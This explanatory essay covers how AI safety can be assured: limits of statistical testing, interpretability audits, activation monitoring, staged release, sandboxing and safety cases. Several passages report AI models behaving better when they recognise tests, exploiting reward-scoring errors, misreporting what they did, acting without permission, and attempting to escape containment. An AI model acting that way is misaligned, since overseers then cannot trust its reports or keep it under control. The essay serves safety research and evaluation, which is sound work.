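| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in a billion flight hours | about 3 billion hours |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that never landed would need about 340 years to fly 3 billion hours, so aviation engineers can't show by testing alone that they have met their target. They also reason from how the aircraft works. If a catastrophe requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the catastrophe would happen about once in 10 billion hours. Confirming each system's failure rate takes only about 300,000 hours of testing, but engineers must understand the design to know that the failures are independent. Nobody understands a large model that well, and agents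 built on the same model tend to fail together.

Most work doesn't need to meet aviation's target. Lawyers make mistakes far more often than once in 100,000 documents, and their clients rely on them without an explanation of how their brains work. Testing can show that a model is good enough for work where failures are tolerable and someone is likely to notice them. But a failure rate that would be excellent for one lawyer may be too high for a model with many users. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests and handles a million requests a day fails about ten times a day. Testing alone won't be enough for failures that must practically never happen, such as an agent disabling a hospital's computers.

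### What the bound takes for granted

The 300 runs must be independent. If a firm asks 30 questions ten times each, and the model either always passes or always fails a given question, the firm learns no more than it would from 30 runs, and the bound is 10% rather than 1%.

The test cases also have to resemble the cases the model will handle in use. Suppose a firm's model handles 300 English contracts correctly in testing, but 2% of the firm's real contracts are in Portuguese. If the model fails on all the Portuguese contracts, its overall failure rate could be as high as 3%.

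Even when the inputs stay the same, a model that tests well for one purpose can be unsafe for another. One neural network that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death gave people with asthma a lower risk than others. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. More tests on the same hospitals' records would have confirmed the network's accuracy, but doctors who used it to decide who could safely go home might have sent home the patients most in need of care. Defenders of testing fairly reply that the mistake would be to use an accurate network for a decision nobody had tested. But someone first has to notice that the tests didn't cover that decision, which is easier if people can see how the model treats asthma.

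The bound also no longer holds once the system changes. Pan and colleagues propose retesting the affected parts after any change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow. They describe a maintenance assistant that finds an outdated procedure and presents it as current, so a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. A programmer can often show that a change to ordinary software affects only one part, but an update to a model's weights may affect anything the model does. A firm that wants the same assurance as before may therefore have to repeat all 300,000 runs.

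Finally, the bound assumes that the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it, and repeating a test that the model can recognise does not check this assumption. Knowledge of the model's internals could help most with this problem. If researchers can find the features that are active when a model recognises a test, they can suppress those features and see whether its behaviour changes. Internal evidence might also show which computations an update changed, so that testers could focus on them. It is less useful for predicting what users will ask, although it can reveal that a model relies on something that won't hold in a new setting.

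### What internal evidence has added

Anthropic tried suppressing such features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, according to its system card (a developer's report on a model's tests), published in September 2025. The model's good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising them. But suppressing features can have side effects, and the researchers may have missed some of the features involved.

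Audits of models with planted flaws can show whether such tools find problems that people don't already know about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the scoring system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. Three of them had access to its weights and training data, and they found the flaw using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

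This is encouraging but weak evidence for interpretability. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had the training data, which included documents about the scoring errors, so the comparison can't separate the value of interpretability tools from the value of searching text. If a flaw arose by accident, the training data might not contain such documents.

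By August 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its models as they ran, using classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), these classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators. Like the linear probe in the Google DeepMind study, a classifier can do this without explaining anything, but it still needs testing. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of attempts to break into a system, a company would have to test it on about 300 realistic attempts and find that it caught them all.

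Internal evidence would do more to replace testing if it could put a limit on what a model might do. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda for working towards such a limit. It borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale while tracking how much the discarded detail matters. Current tools do not bound the effect of what they discard, so nobody can say how much the part that an autoencoder leaves out could change a model's behaviour. The agenda has not yet produced guarantees. In 2024, Anthropic described a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world as "probably infeasible".

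### Making tests closer to use

New test questions are the simplest remedy for contamination and saturation. They take experts' time, and scores on them can't be compared directly with scores on the old questions unless the two sets share some questions. New questions also don't help if the whole test differs from the work the AI is meant to do.

A trial on the firm's own cases deals with that problem and can also compare the model's results with what the staff would have done without it. But it takes professional time, and a small firm may not have 300 suitable cases.

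Developers need realistic trials as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees a model that could work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use. The company recommends tests that match real work in the kind of task and its length. That is good advice, but a test built from past incidents can only include failures that somebody noticed.

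### Staged release and monitoring

A staged release lets the developer gather more evidence from early use. If 1,000 employees each use a model 300 times, the developer gets 300,000 runs on real tasks. If none of those runs has a reported failure, they support an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the failure rate, but only for work like the employees' own, and only if somebody would have noticed every failure.

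OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to customers. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and says that its new requirements slow releases. Tests of this kind have stopped at least one release, without anyone having to explain the model's internals. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission.

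Staged release works less well when the first failure could be a disaster, because a model can do serious damage at the research stage, as in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape their isolated environments. These measures limit the damage from behaviour nobody predicted, but the isolation must be sound to prevent escapes, and a model without internet access is harder to test on work that needs it.

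Monitoring can catch failures after testing ends, including those caused by an update or an unusual request. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false or pause the activity. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour, so the system needs to block actions that could cause fast or irreversible harm before they happen. Help Net Security reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

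Monitoring also depends on recognizing signs of trouble in what a model writes and does. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models become more capable. The company's leaders propose that labs prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, and that the first such test focus on how well people can monitor the model. They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

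### How much should people review?

Human review can catch errors before they do harm, though a reviewer may be worse at spotting rare errors than common ones. Reviewing everything can take up most of the time the agent saves, so it makes sense to review more closely where the agent has more freedom and its mistakes are harder to undo. A lawyer will read a draft memo anyway, but an agent that can send the memo, file it with a court or pay a fee needs someone's approval before each of those actions.

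Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but giving the agent no more access than an untrusted program. The instructions should specify when to stop and ask for help, and the agent shouldn't be able to waive the limits on its access. Enforcing those limits doesn't require understanding the model. For example, a payment system can refuse any transfer above $500, whatever the agent's reasons for requesting it. But this makes the agent less useful for work that needs larger transfers, and a long list of approvals encourages people to click through without reading.

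### Safety cases

Developers still have to decide whether these measures together are enough. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies often write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed such arguments as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

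OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as a goal it hasn't reached, and says that new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation. The documents would cover how training discourages misbehaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists details such as limits on how often a model may recognise tests before training must stop, and tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

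The most useful part may be the rules for disagreement. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. Any senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run, and training would pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time. These rules take staff time and cause delays, and the reviewers still work for a company that wants the run to continue.

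A safety case also has to say how its claims fit together. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes four claims to assess:

1. Training didn't reward models for subverting controls.
2. Strong tests don't make them do it.
3. They haven't tried it during internal use.
4. Anyone monitoring them could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Suppose each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true. If the argument needs all four, the chance that it holds could be as low as 60%. If any one of them would be enough to prevent harm, the chance is much higher than 90%, but only if the claims don't tend to be false together. A model that hid its reasoning and recognised tests could make several of them false at once.

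Mowshowitz thinks that carrying out all of OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if something stopped it. His worry about lists seems right. Developers can test for the failures they think of, and staged release and monitoring may reveal others while they are still small. But none of these would prevent a serious failure that nobody has imagined and that happens without warning. In the proposal that InfoCom describes, OpenAI's leaders similarly concede that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.
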